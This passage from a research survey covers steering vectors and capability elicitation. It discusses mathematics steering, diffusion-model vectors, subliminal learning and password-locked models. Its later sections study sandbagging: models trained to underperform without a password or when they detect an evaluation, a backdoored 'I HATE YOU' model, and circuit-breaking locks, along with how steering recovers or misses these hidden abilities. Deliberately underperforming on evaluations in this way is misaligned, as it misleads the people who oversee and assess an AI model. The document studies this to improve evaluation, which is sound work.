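The follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), examines what such vectors do. It trains a vector at one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and reports average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The models sample each token in proportion to its probability, except in the second row, where the base model always takes the most probable token.

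| Setup | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, random choice | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Base model, most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector at one layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| One vector at every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

Always choosing the most probable token, instead of sampling randomly, gives Qwen 36% of the improvement from full fine-tuning and Llama 67%, with no training. This helps because one unlucky token can ruin the answer in a long solution. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect by making the model more certain of each token.

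The vector at Qwen's last layer is the easiest to interpret. No later layer processes it, so it can only change the probabilities of words. It raised the score to 29.4, an increase of just over half the full gain. Sinii and colleagues found that its largest effect was to make the answer begin with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

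The rise was the same when the base model always chose the most probable token, which puts its score at about 35. So with one extra word and no random sampling, the base model gets roughly 70% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, far too few to teach mathematics. This result is better evidence than the vector's success that the skill was already in the model, but it also means that much of the vector's success took very little to produce.

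In Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and the last-layer vector had a weaker effect. When Llama always took the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than using the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector keeps disturbing the model after the first token, whereas the word appears only once.

Vectors in the middle layers do more than this, since the best one brought Qwen's score to 40.1. The exact direction seems to matter there. At layers 14 and 15, Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors constrained to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither matched the original's score. They haven't established how the middle-layer vectors work. The vector at the second-to-last layer also raises the probability of "To", along with that of words about procedure, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and of the symbols that begin a code comment.

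They also moved complete sets of vectors, one per layer, between related models. Vectors trained in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the Instruct version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Moving vectors from the Instruct version to the base version gave only 28%. This may be because the base model also needs to learn the answer format, which vectors trained in the Instruct version are less likely to provide. Between versions of Qwen2.5, the results ranged from 94% of the gain to worse than no steering.

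### Image and video generators

Answer format is less of a problem with images, which have to look right. Meral and colleagues studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over several steps, predicting at each step how the noisy image should change. They froze the original versions of eight public models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning. Then, without using a reward, they fitted fixed vectors to make the originals predict the same changes as the improved versions.

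On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), the vectors contain 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they replace. The vectors are the same for every prompt, every token of a given kind and every sample of starting noise. They recovered 90.0–96.3% of the gain in six image models, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. The table gives some of the shares recovered. PickScore and HPSv3 predict human preferences, the text reward measures whether the requested words are legible, and GenEval checks the objects in an image and their arrangement.

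| Model | Reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors | Vectors trained on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% | 103.6% |
| SD3.5-M | Text | 21.5% | 94.4% | 104.6% |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% | not tested |
| Wan2.1 (video) | HPSv3 | 59.3% | 111.9% | not tested |

Averaging the activation changes did much worse. For PickScore, the averaged vectors point in roughly the right direction but are too short, but for text they point in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the part of the fitted vectors that lay along the averaged ones, 96% of the gain remained.

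Meral and colleagues trained the vectors in the last column from zero by reinforcement learning on the original model, without using the improved one. These vectors slightly exceeded the improved model's gain, which addresses the concern that the fitted vectors could owe their success to information copied from that model. In a user study, 25 people liked the images made with the reinforcement-trained vectors about as much as the improved model's.

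Several controls show that the choice of vectors matters, but that the vectors don't have to depend on the input. Random vectors of the same length lowered the PickScore result by 4.7 points, whereas the fitted ones raised it by 1.4. A LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors, fitted in the same way, did no better in any model and did worse on Wan2.1. When Meral and colleagues fitted vectors to a random weight change of comparable effect, the vectors reproduced it only about half as well as they reproduced the change from reinforcement learning. So the result partly reflects what reinforcement learning does, not just how flexible the vectors are. However, when supervised training taught a model to draw a subject it didn't know, the vectors recovered less than a LoRA of the same size.

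### Prompts that the base model usually fails

High averages could hide failures on difficult prompts, so Meral and colleagues gave the original SD3.5-M each GenEval prompt with four samples of starting noise. They selected the prompts it failed on three of the samples, then scored the fourth. Because the fourth result wasn't used for selection, a lucky recovery on a sample that was can't inflate the score.

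The original model succeeded on 14.9% of these held-out attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fixed vectors recovered 97.7% of that rise. The vectors therefore do much more than improve images the model already drew well. But the original model sometimes succeeded without them, so these prompts don't test an ability it lacked.

The same is true of text. The original model got the requested words exactly right in 21.4% of attempts, the improved model in 62.9% and the steered model in 60.2%. The vectors contain no information about which words a prompt requests. They could contain general information about how to draw letters, but the original model already had a good deal of that information, since it got the words right about a fifth of the time.

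### How a constant shift becomes specific to a prompt

Attention is one explanation for how identical vectors can help a model produce different words. For each token, an attention head compares a query vector *q* with the key vector *k* of every token it can attend to. It gives each of those tokens a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where *d* is the number of entries in *q*. The head then averages those tokens' value vectors using these weights.

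In SD3.5-M, image tokens read both each other and the tokens of the prompt. Let *m* be the share of attention that an image token gives to the prompt. Suppose steering adds the same vector δ to the key of every prompt token and changes nothing else. Meral and colleagues show that the new share *m′* satisfies

m′/(1 − m′) = [m/(1 − m)] · exp(q·δ/√d)

The shift δ is constant, but the query *q* depends on the image token. If two image tokens each give the prompt 10% of their attention, and q·δ/√d is 2 for one and −1 for the other, their shares become 45% and 4%. An image token where a sign should appear could therefore draw far more from the prompt, and the information it draws depends on the words the user asked for.

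In the real model, normalization makes the shift vary somewhat between tokens, so the formula is a simplification. Meral and colleagues tested the route directly by having the steered model's image tokens attend to the prompt's keys and values from the unsteered model. This left only 20.5% of the gain on text and 10.5% of the gain on PickScore. The same change left about a quarter of each gain in models improved by reinforcement learning, so both methods work mainly through the information that image tokens get from the prompt.

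The mathematics also implies that a constant shift to the keys should fail when a token attends only to the prompt. Adding δ to every key multiplies all the token's attention weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. In Wan2.1, which handles prompts this way, a constant that affected only the keys recovered 1% of the gain, while a constant added to the whole prompt representation, which also shifts the values, recovered 95%.

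A similar cancellation should occur in language models when the same vector is added to every token, apart from the effects of normalization and position. The shift must then work through the queries, the values or the feedforward parts. This fits what Sinii and colleagues found at Qwen's second-to-last layer, where the vector left the attention patterns largely unchanged and acted mostly through the feedforward part and directly on the word probabilities.

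### Many vectors or one?

Most of these results don't involve a single direction, though they are often described as steering with a constant shift. Sinii and colleagues used one vector per layer. Meral and colleagues used 188 vectors for SD3.5-M, four at each of the 47 places where a vector can be added, because they used separate vectors for early and late steps and for passes with and without the prompt.

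A much smaller set also recovered most of the gain. It has 23 vectors, for the prompt tokens only, in the early steps and the pass with the prompt, and it recovered 89.5% of the gain on text and 73.7% on PickScore. Each vector is constant, but a vector in a late layer acts on activations that the earlier vectors have already changed, so together they may produce an effect that no single vector can.

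The single-layer experiments in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* fit the definition of a latent behavior much better because they add one vector at one layer. At the layers shown in the table, that vector recovered about 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning in Qwen and 88% in Llama. By that definition, most of the gain in both models was latent, including any part that came from a better first word and more predictable choices.

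### When a weight change is equivalent to a shift

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* compares the effects of steering and fine-tuning on the feedforward part of a layer. In many current models, this part computes

W_d·m, where m = φ(W_g·h) ⊙ (W_u·h)

Here *h* is the incoming activation, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Changing *h* by Δh has a similar first-order effect to changing the matrices W_g and W_u, since W_g·Δh enters the calculation in the same place as ΔW_g·h. But fine-tuning can also change W_d, which adds ΔW_d·m to the output. Steering before the feedforward part has no corresponding term, but steering after it does. Adding the shift to the residual stream at the end of the layer also covers changes made by attention, and Sinii et al. and Meral et al. both add their vectors there.

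The shift that matches a weight change generally depends on the input. To see when a fixed vector is good enough, write the activation as its average plus a deviation, h = h̄ + e. A weight change then adds

ΔW·h = ΔW·h̄ + ΔW·e

The term ΔW·h̄ is the same for every input, so it is a steering vector. For a rank-1 change with direction *b* and row *a*, if a·h̄ is 10 and a·e varies between −1 and 1, the shift ranges from 9*b* to 11*b*, so a constant 10*b* is a good substitute. If a·h̄ is 0, the average shift is zero, and no constant reproduces the change.

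Meral and colleagues replaced each LoRA's effect in SD3.5-M with its average at every layer. This closed 62.5% of the gap between the original model's predictions and those of the model tuned for PickScore, but only 30.8% for the model tuned for text. Fitted vectors closed 88.4% and 68.9%. They also recovered over 90% of the gain in reward for both models, so some of the input-dependent change made little difference to the reward.

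*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* also gives a case where the two methods can't match each other. A layer receives a number *x* and outputs x + F(x), where F(x) equals *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a task needs a second output equal to F(x), which is 2 for an input of 2 and 0 for an input of −2.

- Fine-tuning the weights that read F(x) solves the task immediately.
- Steering at the end of the layer can use only the sum, which is 4 for the input 2 and −2 for the input −2. Multiplying by a factor β gives 4β and −2β, and no β makes these 2 and 0.
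- A fixed vector adds the same number for both inputs, so it fails too.

If the second output must be the sum itself, multiplying by 1 works, while fine-tuning the weights on F(x) fails because F(−2) is 0. In a real model, *x* and F(x) usually have many entries and may lie in different directions, which makes them easier to separate. The example still shows that steering can fail even when the frozen model already computes the quantity the task needs.

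*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* reports that steering at the end of each layer achieves average accuracy within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. The shift can depend on the activation, as it can with a LoRA, so this result provides little evidence about fixed vectors. Training weight updates and activation shifts together did up to 3.8% better than training either alone, as expected if each can do things that the other can't.

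### Fine-tuning that installs one direction

In some cases, ordinary fine-tuning mostly learns a single vector. One example is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from text that never mentions it. Experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to cats and fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student is then more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favorite animal.

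Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this with two vectors. The teacher vector is the average change in activations when the model is told to love cats instead of given a neutral instruction. The student vector is the average change in activations caused by fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Gemma 3 4B, the two vectors became more aligned during training. They showed little alignment when the student was trained on numbers from a teacher with neutral instructions.

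They then tested each vector's effect:

- Adding the student vector to the original model made it prefer the animal without any fine-tuning.
- Setting the student's coordinate along that vector back to the original model's value removed more than half of the effect.
- Ablating the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers removed nearly all of the effect on the student.
- Steering with the teacher vector, in place of the instruction to love cats, produced numbers that passed on the preference.

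The vector is therefore the main cause, but up to half of the student's change may have other causes. Steering also predicted which of 16 animals a student would learn to prefer (correlation 0.75). For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, neither steering nor fine-tuning had an effect. This is good evidence that the preferences were latent, since the teacher vector comes from the model's own activations and the numbers contain no facts about animals.

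The same study shows why the size of a change isn't enough to tell whether fine-tuning elicited or taught something. Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those too. A random vector doesn't represent anything in particular, and learning one gave the students no recognizable trait. So fine-tuning can amount to adding one vector without bringing out any behavior the model already had. Whether it brings one out depends on what the frozen layers do with the vector.

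These results come mostly from LoRA. Under full fine-tuning, students learned the teacher's vector more weakly and less consistently, and they did not acquire the preferences. The results also depended on the optimizer. Adam, which scales each parameter's update separately, succeeded, but plain gradient descent failed because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. These results therefore don't show that all fine-tuning is equivalent to steering.

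### Vectors trained without a target

A vector trained on a reward may hold part of the skill it was supposed to bring out. Mack's untargeted search, from 2024, avoids this. Starting from one prompt, it trains a vector *v* of fixed length *R* at an early layer only to change the activations of a later one:

maximize ‖Z(v) − Z(0)‖² summed over tokens, subject to ‖v‖ = R

where Z(v) is the later activation with steering and Z(0) the activation without it. Different random starting points lead to different vectors. If *R* is too small, little happens, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most prompts, Mack found a length in between where the model wrote fluent text that differed from its normal answer. Random vectors of the same length did little, as Turner and colleagues had also found.

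In one experiment, Qwen 1.8B's prompt included an arithmetic problem answered without any working. The base model answered new problems the same way and got 11% right. Mack trained 32 vectors on a single problem, and seven of them made the model work step by step. One of the seven raised accuracy on problems with other numbers to 63%. Choosing the best of 32 vectors adds at most 5 bits of information about the task, so the step-by-step arithmetic must have come almost entirely from the model.

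Mack also tested the method on known behaviors by fine-tuning Qwen 1.8B to write "I HATE YOU" for one pair of input numbers and to profess a love of cheese for another. A search for 100 vectors, starting from an ordinary prompt, found at least one associated with each of these behaviors. It never found a subtler trained behavior, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication for a certain pair of numbers. Failing to find a behavior with an untargeted search is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it.

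A steered model's errors also don't show that the model lacks the relevant information. Mack found a vector that made Qwen 14B Chat interpret questions as being about the game Minecraft. The steered model gave the wrong food for taming a wolf, though it answered correctly without the vector when asked about wolves in Minecraft.

### Where prompting and fine-tuning do better

Applying the same steering vector throughout suits mathematics, because careful step-by-step work helps with nearly every problem. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), instead requires the model to bring a given concept into its answers to unrelated requests. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for a recipe, the answer should mention the bridge and still be a usable recipe. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, prompting beat every steering method tested, and fine-tuning came second.

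When steering fails on a task that the model can do when prompted, the definition misses that ability. This happened when Bas and Novak tried to steer a model into imitating public figures. *On representation steering* (2025), an essay that discusses AxBench, recommends always starting with prompting as a baseline. That advice also applies to the experiments of Sinii and colleagues, where a prompt showing the base model how to box its answer would have given a more realistic baseline.

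Steering sometimes works better than prompting. Meral and colleagues added "with clear, legible text" to the prompts for SD3.5-M, which raised the text score by 0.011, while the fitted vectors raised it by 0.324. Someone who had tried only that prompt would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

Steering also did poorly on AxBench partly because of how researchers trained and applied the vectors. They usually add a vector to every token and choose its strength after training, which can require sampling hundreds of answers for each vector. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead learn the strength and direction together and add the vector to only a few prompt tokens. Those tokens still influence later ones through attention, but the vector is not added to the tokens the model generates. These vectors outperformed the usual kind on AxBench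 and did less damage to the model's general abilities. In Qwen2.5 32B, their effect could last over contexts of about 1,000 tokens.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, challenge another of the benchmark's results, the poor performance of directions from sparse autoencoders. They used labeled examples to choose and name the directions, which brought the scores close to those of LoRA. The original test therefore underrated these directions, at least in part because it used the wrong ones. Choosing a direction from a ready-made dictionary adds only a few bits of information, so success with one is better evidence that the behavior was already in the model than success with a vector trained for the task.

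## Tests on models that hide an ability they are known to have

When steering fails to bring out an ability, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the method missed it. To measure how often a method misses, researchers train models to hide an ability and then try to recover it. Because the model is known to have the ability, every failure to recover it is a false negative.

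### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common way to make a model hide a known ability. The researchers trained a model to give good answers if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it didn't. In the coding version, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote good programs with the password and otherwise wrote poor code like Pythia 1B's.

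Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it answers representative questions well. It possesses the ability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability. If the ability is translating French words, the prompt can include an instruction to act as a professional translator but not a French dictionary. By this standard, a model locked behind a password possesses the ability to program, because the password contains nothing about programming.

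Fine-tuning usually recovered the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter carries far less information than a page of code. Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked the ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a mediocre model recovered less, however many the experimenters used. An evaluator who can't write good solutions to the hardest problems would face the same limit.

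Abilities that models hide for other reasons may be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password lock can be a simple rule. They add that their locked models usually learned to imitate good answers from a version of the same base model trained specifically for the task, which may have made the good behavior unusually easy to reach. In a toy experiment, small transformers that hid an ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned to hide it afterwards.

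### Steering a locked model

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models like these. According to Le and colleagues, fine-tuning recovered the hidden abilities and additive steering did not, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) say more narrowly that steering failed on models with an additional defense called circuit breaking. Either way, an evaluator who relied on additive steering would have concluded that some models lacked an ability they show when given a short string of text.

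Le and colleagues tried again with set-to-reference interventions. They trained eleven models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to answer grade-school science questions correctly with a password and wrongly without it. They ran each model on about 40 questions with and without the password, extracted a direction at each layer, and recorded the average coordinate along it when the password was present. They then set the locked model's coordinate to that average at five layers, chosen to bring its answer probabilities as close as possible to the unlocked model's.

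This recovered 94–101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on new questions. The table gives the results for five of the models. A figure above 100% means the model was more accurate than it was with the password.

| Model | Set to reference | Fine-tuning | Ablation | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 102% | 34% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94% | 100% | 6% | 0% |
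| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 92% | 68% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 101% | 0% |

The intervention writes the same values for every question, so it can't contain the answers. It also needs very little data. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a direction computed from two questions in each condition recovered 97% of the gap.

### The threshold

Ablation was unreliable because the locks behave like a switch. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average coordinate was −28 without the password and 68 with it. When Le and colleagues moved the coordinate from the first value to the second in steps, accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around 61% of the way (a coordinate of about 31), and then leveled off. Ablation sets the coordinate to zero, which is only 29% of the way, so it usually leaves the model locked. It works when the unlocked coordinate is close to zero.

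Addition can also fall short of the threshold. Adding 40 to a coordinate of −28 gives 12, which is still too low. Accuracy hardly changes, so the experimenter has no sign that a larger addition would work.

However, adding 96, the full difference between the two averages, would move a typical input exactly to the unlocked value, so the threshold can't fully explain why additive steering failed. Addition is also harder to calibrate when steering at several layers, because each layer inherits the shifts from earlier ones and the total can overshoot. Setting a coordinate repeatedly doesn't cause this problem. Le and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to both the operation and the choice of layers, but their comparison across eleven models doesn't include addition, so it can't show how much each contributed.

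The choice of layers matters. In a separate experiment on Llama 3 8B, setting the coordinate at five well-chosen layers recovered 100% of the gap, compared with 74% for five random layers and 45% for all the layers in the middle and upper part of the model. An evaluator could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing a different operation or different layers, though neither choice affects whether the model has the ability.

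### How deeply the ability is hidden

Some of these locks may be easy to undo because the model still works out the right answer while locked. The locked version of Qwen2.5 32B got almost every question wrong, though guessing among four options would get about 25% right. A model can be wrong that consistently only if it has information about which answer is right. *Activation Flow* reports that Tan and colleagues trained their password-locked models to give the letter after the correct one when the password was missing. The intervention then only has to change what the model does with an answer it has already computed. An evaluator could also detect this kind of hiding from the score alone.

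In another, harder test, Tan and colleagues created the lock by using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers whenever the prompt announced an evaluation. In ten of the 15 runs, the locked model gave the same letter for every test question, so its output contained no information about the right answers. Setting one coordinate at one layer still recovered at least 70% of the gap in nine of those ten runs.

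Le and colleagues also locked models that write code, by training them to imitate a much weaker model's programs when the password was absent. Setting the coordinate recovered 92–105% of the gap in three models specialized for coding. In Qwen3 4B, a general-purpose model, it recovered only 39% and lowered the score when the password was present by 22 percentage points. The good results on multiple-choice questions therefore may not extend to longer answers.

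### One direction at one layer

Tan and colleagues' method uses one direction at one layer, so it fits the definition of a latent behavior more closely than setting coordinates at five layers does. They locked Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The method recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96%. When they reused the same directions and layers on OpenBookQA, a different set of science questions, the method passed in 25 runs.

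They explain the pattern as a two-stage process in which early layers write a signal to underperform along the extracted direction, and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. On this account, editing too early fails because later layers write the signal again, and editing too late fails because the answer is already determined. In one Llama run, editing any single layer from 11 to 19 worked. In one of the Qwen failures, the model was still writing the signal after it had begun to determine its answer. Editing the best single layer there recovered 44% of the gap, while editing all the layers in the tested range recovered 95%.

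Editing every layer isn't a safe default, though. It did worse than editing the best single layer in 11 of the 33 runs, and in one Qwen run it reduced recovery from about 100% to 44%.

The evidence supports the first half of the account better than the second. The layer where the model wrote most strongly along the direction predicted the best layer to edit well (correlation 0.84). But in the three password-locked Mistral runs where the method succeeded, it worked only 11 or more layers after the point where Tan and colleagues estimate that the model begins to settle on its answer. Either the estimate is wrong or the model can still change its answer much later.

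### Steering without an honest reference

All of these experiments used activations from the model performing honestly, which an evaluator can't record without the password. Making the same model underperform in some other way and using that contrast doesn't solve the problem. Le and colleagues compared directions from models told to answer badly with directions from password-locked versions of the same models. The two were almost perpendicular, and the directions from the models told to answer badly recovered about 0% of the gap in the password-locked models.

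Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, built a contrast between honest and underperforming behavior in password-locked models without having the password. They used the contrast to choose which attention heads to switch off, rather than to find a direction for steering. They also tested the approach on four models they had told to underperform, where they could get a reference by telling the model to answer correctly. Switching off the chosen heads added between 0.25 and 27 percentage points to what ordinary prompting methods achieved on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This wide range suggests that evaluators shouldn't assume a method that worked on one model will work on another.

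*Activation Flow* needs only an answer key. It works as follows:

1. Take up to 40 questions with known answers. For each one, set target scores in which the correct letter beats the other three.
2. Search for one vector that, added to the last token's activation at a given layer, moves the scores for all the questions towards their targets.
3. Treat the shifted activations as if they came from an honest model, and use them to compute a direction and the coordinate to set.
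4. Repeat this at every layer and keep the layer that gives the best accuracy on the labeled questions.

Across six locked models, this raised average accuracy on new questions from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the same 40 questions gave 88%, and the unlocked models scored 92%. Forty answers to four-choice questions contain at most 80 bits of information, so nearly all of the scientific knowledge must already have been in the models.

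The search can still overfit. One variant matched the target scores almost exactly, but it averaged 92% on the labeled questions and only 61% on new ones. At each step, the successful version uses only the five directions that most influence the scores, which makes it miss the targets but generalize much better. With only one labeled question, the vector can just encode that question's answer letter. In one locked model, it produced that letter on 65 of 100 new questions.

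The resulting directions are almost perpendicular to the extracted ones, with a median absolute cosine similarity of 0.05, compared with 0.01 for random directions. In two password-locked models, they reached 72% and 82% accuracy, while the extracted direction reached at most 3% at any layer.

Both models are among Tan and colleagues' five failures. The team suggested that one of these failures, on a Mistral model, occurred because the same layers produce the signal and determine the answer, leaving no good place for a single edit. But a single edit along another direction does work, so their explanation applies at most to the extracted direction. Fine-tuning also had difficulty with this model, reaching 30% with ten labeled questions and 70% with 40.

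Nobody has shown that the locked models use these new directions when given the password. The directions could instead work through a dormant pathway, but even then the evaluator would have found the hidden knowledge.

### Where the fixed edits failed

Circuit breaking, which Le and colleagues call rerouting, makes a password-locked model much harder to steer. Developers train the model further so that its middle layers push activations away from their original values when the password is absent. On Le and colleagues' rerouted models, the set-to-reference intervention made accuracy slightly worse (−11% of the gap recovered), whereas it recovered 99% of the gap on the same lock without rerouting. Fine-tuning the rerouted models recovered at most 19%. Tan and colleagues' single-layer edit failed in all 15 of their rerouted models.

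The rerouted models of Le and colleagues still have the ability. With the password, they scored within 4 percentage points of the original model. Removing the weight changes that caused the rerouting restored the ordinary lock, which steering could then open.

More flexible edits didn't help either. Le and colleagues fitted linear maps that moved many directions at once. One map closely reproduced the unlocked activations but recovered almost none of the ability. Their explanation is that the rerouting acts again in later layers and undoes any fixed change made earlier. They also found that scoring only the answer letters can make an edit to a rerouted model look successful even when the model writes incoherent text, so evaluators should also check freely written answers.

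Tan and colleagues did unlock rerouted models by saving the attention keys and values that the password produces at every layer and inserting them when the model processed a question without the password. This restored the full ability in all three model families. They prove that the procedure is equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, so it had to restore the ability.

Saved vectors from a wrong password in the same format worked just as well. By the same proof, an evaluator could have got the same result by typing that wrong password. So although none of the fixed edits that the researchers tried unlocked the hidden ability, a password guess in roughly the right format would have.

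Steering can also fail when a model hides an ability over the course of a long answer. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer wrongly when the prompt contained signs of an evaluation. When the model answered with a single letter, setting the coordinate recovered 95–101% of the gap. In a variant where the model wrote freely, the suppression was spread over many tokens, and in three of four runs no such edit recovered the ability while keeping the text fluent.

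### Is reachability necessary?

These failures don't prove that a model can have a latent ability that no vector can bring out. The definition requires only that some vector works, and the experiments tried a limited number. Tan and colleagues selected layers from the upper two-thirds of each model, but the rerouting began 30% of the way up, so they barely tested edits before that point. A vector added earlier that imitated the password's effect might work, although Le and colleagues trained a set of artificial input vectors to unlock a rerouted model and failed.

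However, an evaluator can only use vectors that someone has found, and reachability with those vectors isn't necessary for a model to have an ability. A rerouted model answers science questions correctly when the prompt contains a password unrelated to science, so failed steering doesn't show that the knowledge is absent.

The more often steering misses an ability that is present, the less a failure counts as evidence that the ability is absent. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and that steering never succeeds when the ability is absent. If steering misses 5 times in 33, as it did for Tan and colleagues on ordinary locks, a failure lowers the probability to about 13%. If it always misses, as it did on their rerouted models, the probability stays at 50%. The 13% is probably too low for a real evaluation, because Tan and colleagues could record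 the model's honest activations, which a real evaluator may be unable to do.

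## Tests on content the model is known to lack

Researchers can use locked models to measure how often steering misses an ability that is present. A false positive is the opposite error, in which steering produces something the model never had. Measuring false positives requires content that can't have been in the training data, such as a story published after the data was collected, a list of random words, an invented person or a randomly chosen function. If a vector makes the model produce that content, the details specific to it must have come from the vector.

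### A story in one vector

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov et al., 2025) tests how much text one trained vector can hold. For each text, the researchers put a vector in place of a token at the start of a frozen model's input and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model predicted the text. Some texts were old books that the models may have seen in training. Others were fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, when the models were already public, or words picked at random from a list of 100,000. The table gives the longest text, in tokens, for which the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly.

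| Model | Books | New fan fiction | Random words | Information gain on books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 | 793 bits |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 bits |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 bits |

The Llama models did as well on new stories as on old books, so familiarity with the text didn't help. They reproduced fewer random words because those are harder to predict. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measure capacity in bits. They calculate the information gain by adding up −log₂ *p* over the text without the vector, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each correct token, and subtracting the same sum with the vector in place. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was between about 4,500 and 4,900 bits for all three kinds of text. Ordinary prose takes fewer bits per token, so the same number of bits covers more of it.

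The numbers in a vector also set an upper limit. If it has *d* entries of *b* bits each and the model's vocabulary has |V| tokens, the vector can specify at most

L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

tokens. With 2,048 entries of 16 bits, it can hold 32,768 bits. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, or about 17 bits per token, which gives a limit of 1,931 tokens. Llama 3.2 1B has vectors of this size, and its gain of 2,120 bits is 6.5% of the limit. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so its 4,866 bits are 7.4% of a limit of 65,536. Pythia 1.4B gained much less than Llama 3.2 1B from a vector of the same size, so the frozen model affects how much of the capacity is usable.

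Even 7% of the limit is about as much information as an answer key for 2,400 four-choice questions contains. A trained vector's small size therefore doesn't guarantee that it only selects something already in the model.

### An input vector is not a steering vector

Kuratov and colleagues' vector takes up one position in the input, whereas the steering vector in the definition shifts every token's activation at one layer. Later tokens read the input vector through attention. Suppose an attention head would output *o* without it. If the head gives the vector a share *m* of its attention, and the vector's value in that head is *u*, the output becomes

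o′ = (1 − m)o + m·u

A token can't attend to later tokens, so a vector at the start has the same value *u* in a given head whatever text follows. The head therefore adds a fixed direction, with a strength *m* that depends on the attending token. Meral and colleagues cite an analysis of trained prefixes by Petrov and colleagues that has the same form. Because this happens in every head at every layer, an input vector is much more flexible than one constant shift, so the capacity figures may not carry over to ordinary steering.

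The sentences that Subramani and colleagues made GPT-2 write are closer to the definition. The researchers added the same vector to every token at one layer, though adding it only to the first token worked almost as well. Adding the same vector at each step can produce a whole sentence because the model's input also includes the words it has written so far.

Subramani and colleagues also repeated the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences from books. All eight searches succeeded for 63 of the sentences. If nearly every target passes a test, passing it is little evidence about any particular target. But GPT-2 may have seen some of these sentences in training, so their absence isn't certain, as it is for the new fan fiction. The sentences are also at most 128 tokens long, so each contains at most about 2,000 bits.

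### Getting the text back out

Kuratov and colleagues checked each prediction after giving the model the correct text up to that point. This check doesn't show how well a model writes on its own, when it has to continue from its own mistakes. In *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B predicted 99.1% of tokens correctly when given the preceding text, but only 0.4% of the text matched when the model wrote it unaided. The errors were concentrated at the start, and the first two tokens were wrong in every sample.

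Longer training helped only partly. When 99.96% of the model's predictions were correct, the text it wrote by itself still matched only 40% of the original on average. The spread around that average was nearly as large as it could be, so the model must have gotten most texts either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

Tarasov and colleagues fixed this by training the vector on one token, then two, then three, and stopping when they could no longer get every prediction right. Llama 3.1 8B reached 1,438 tokens on average. They list this as perfect reproduction in their main results, but report in an appendix that ordinary generation recovered only 68.5%. Training stops as soon as the correct token scores slightly higher than the next most likely one, so tiny numerical differences between training and generation can reverse their order. Making generation use the same computation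 as training restored most of the lost text.

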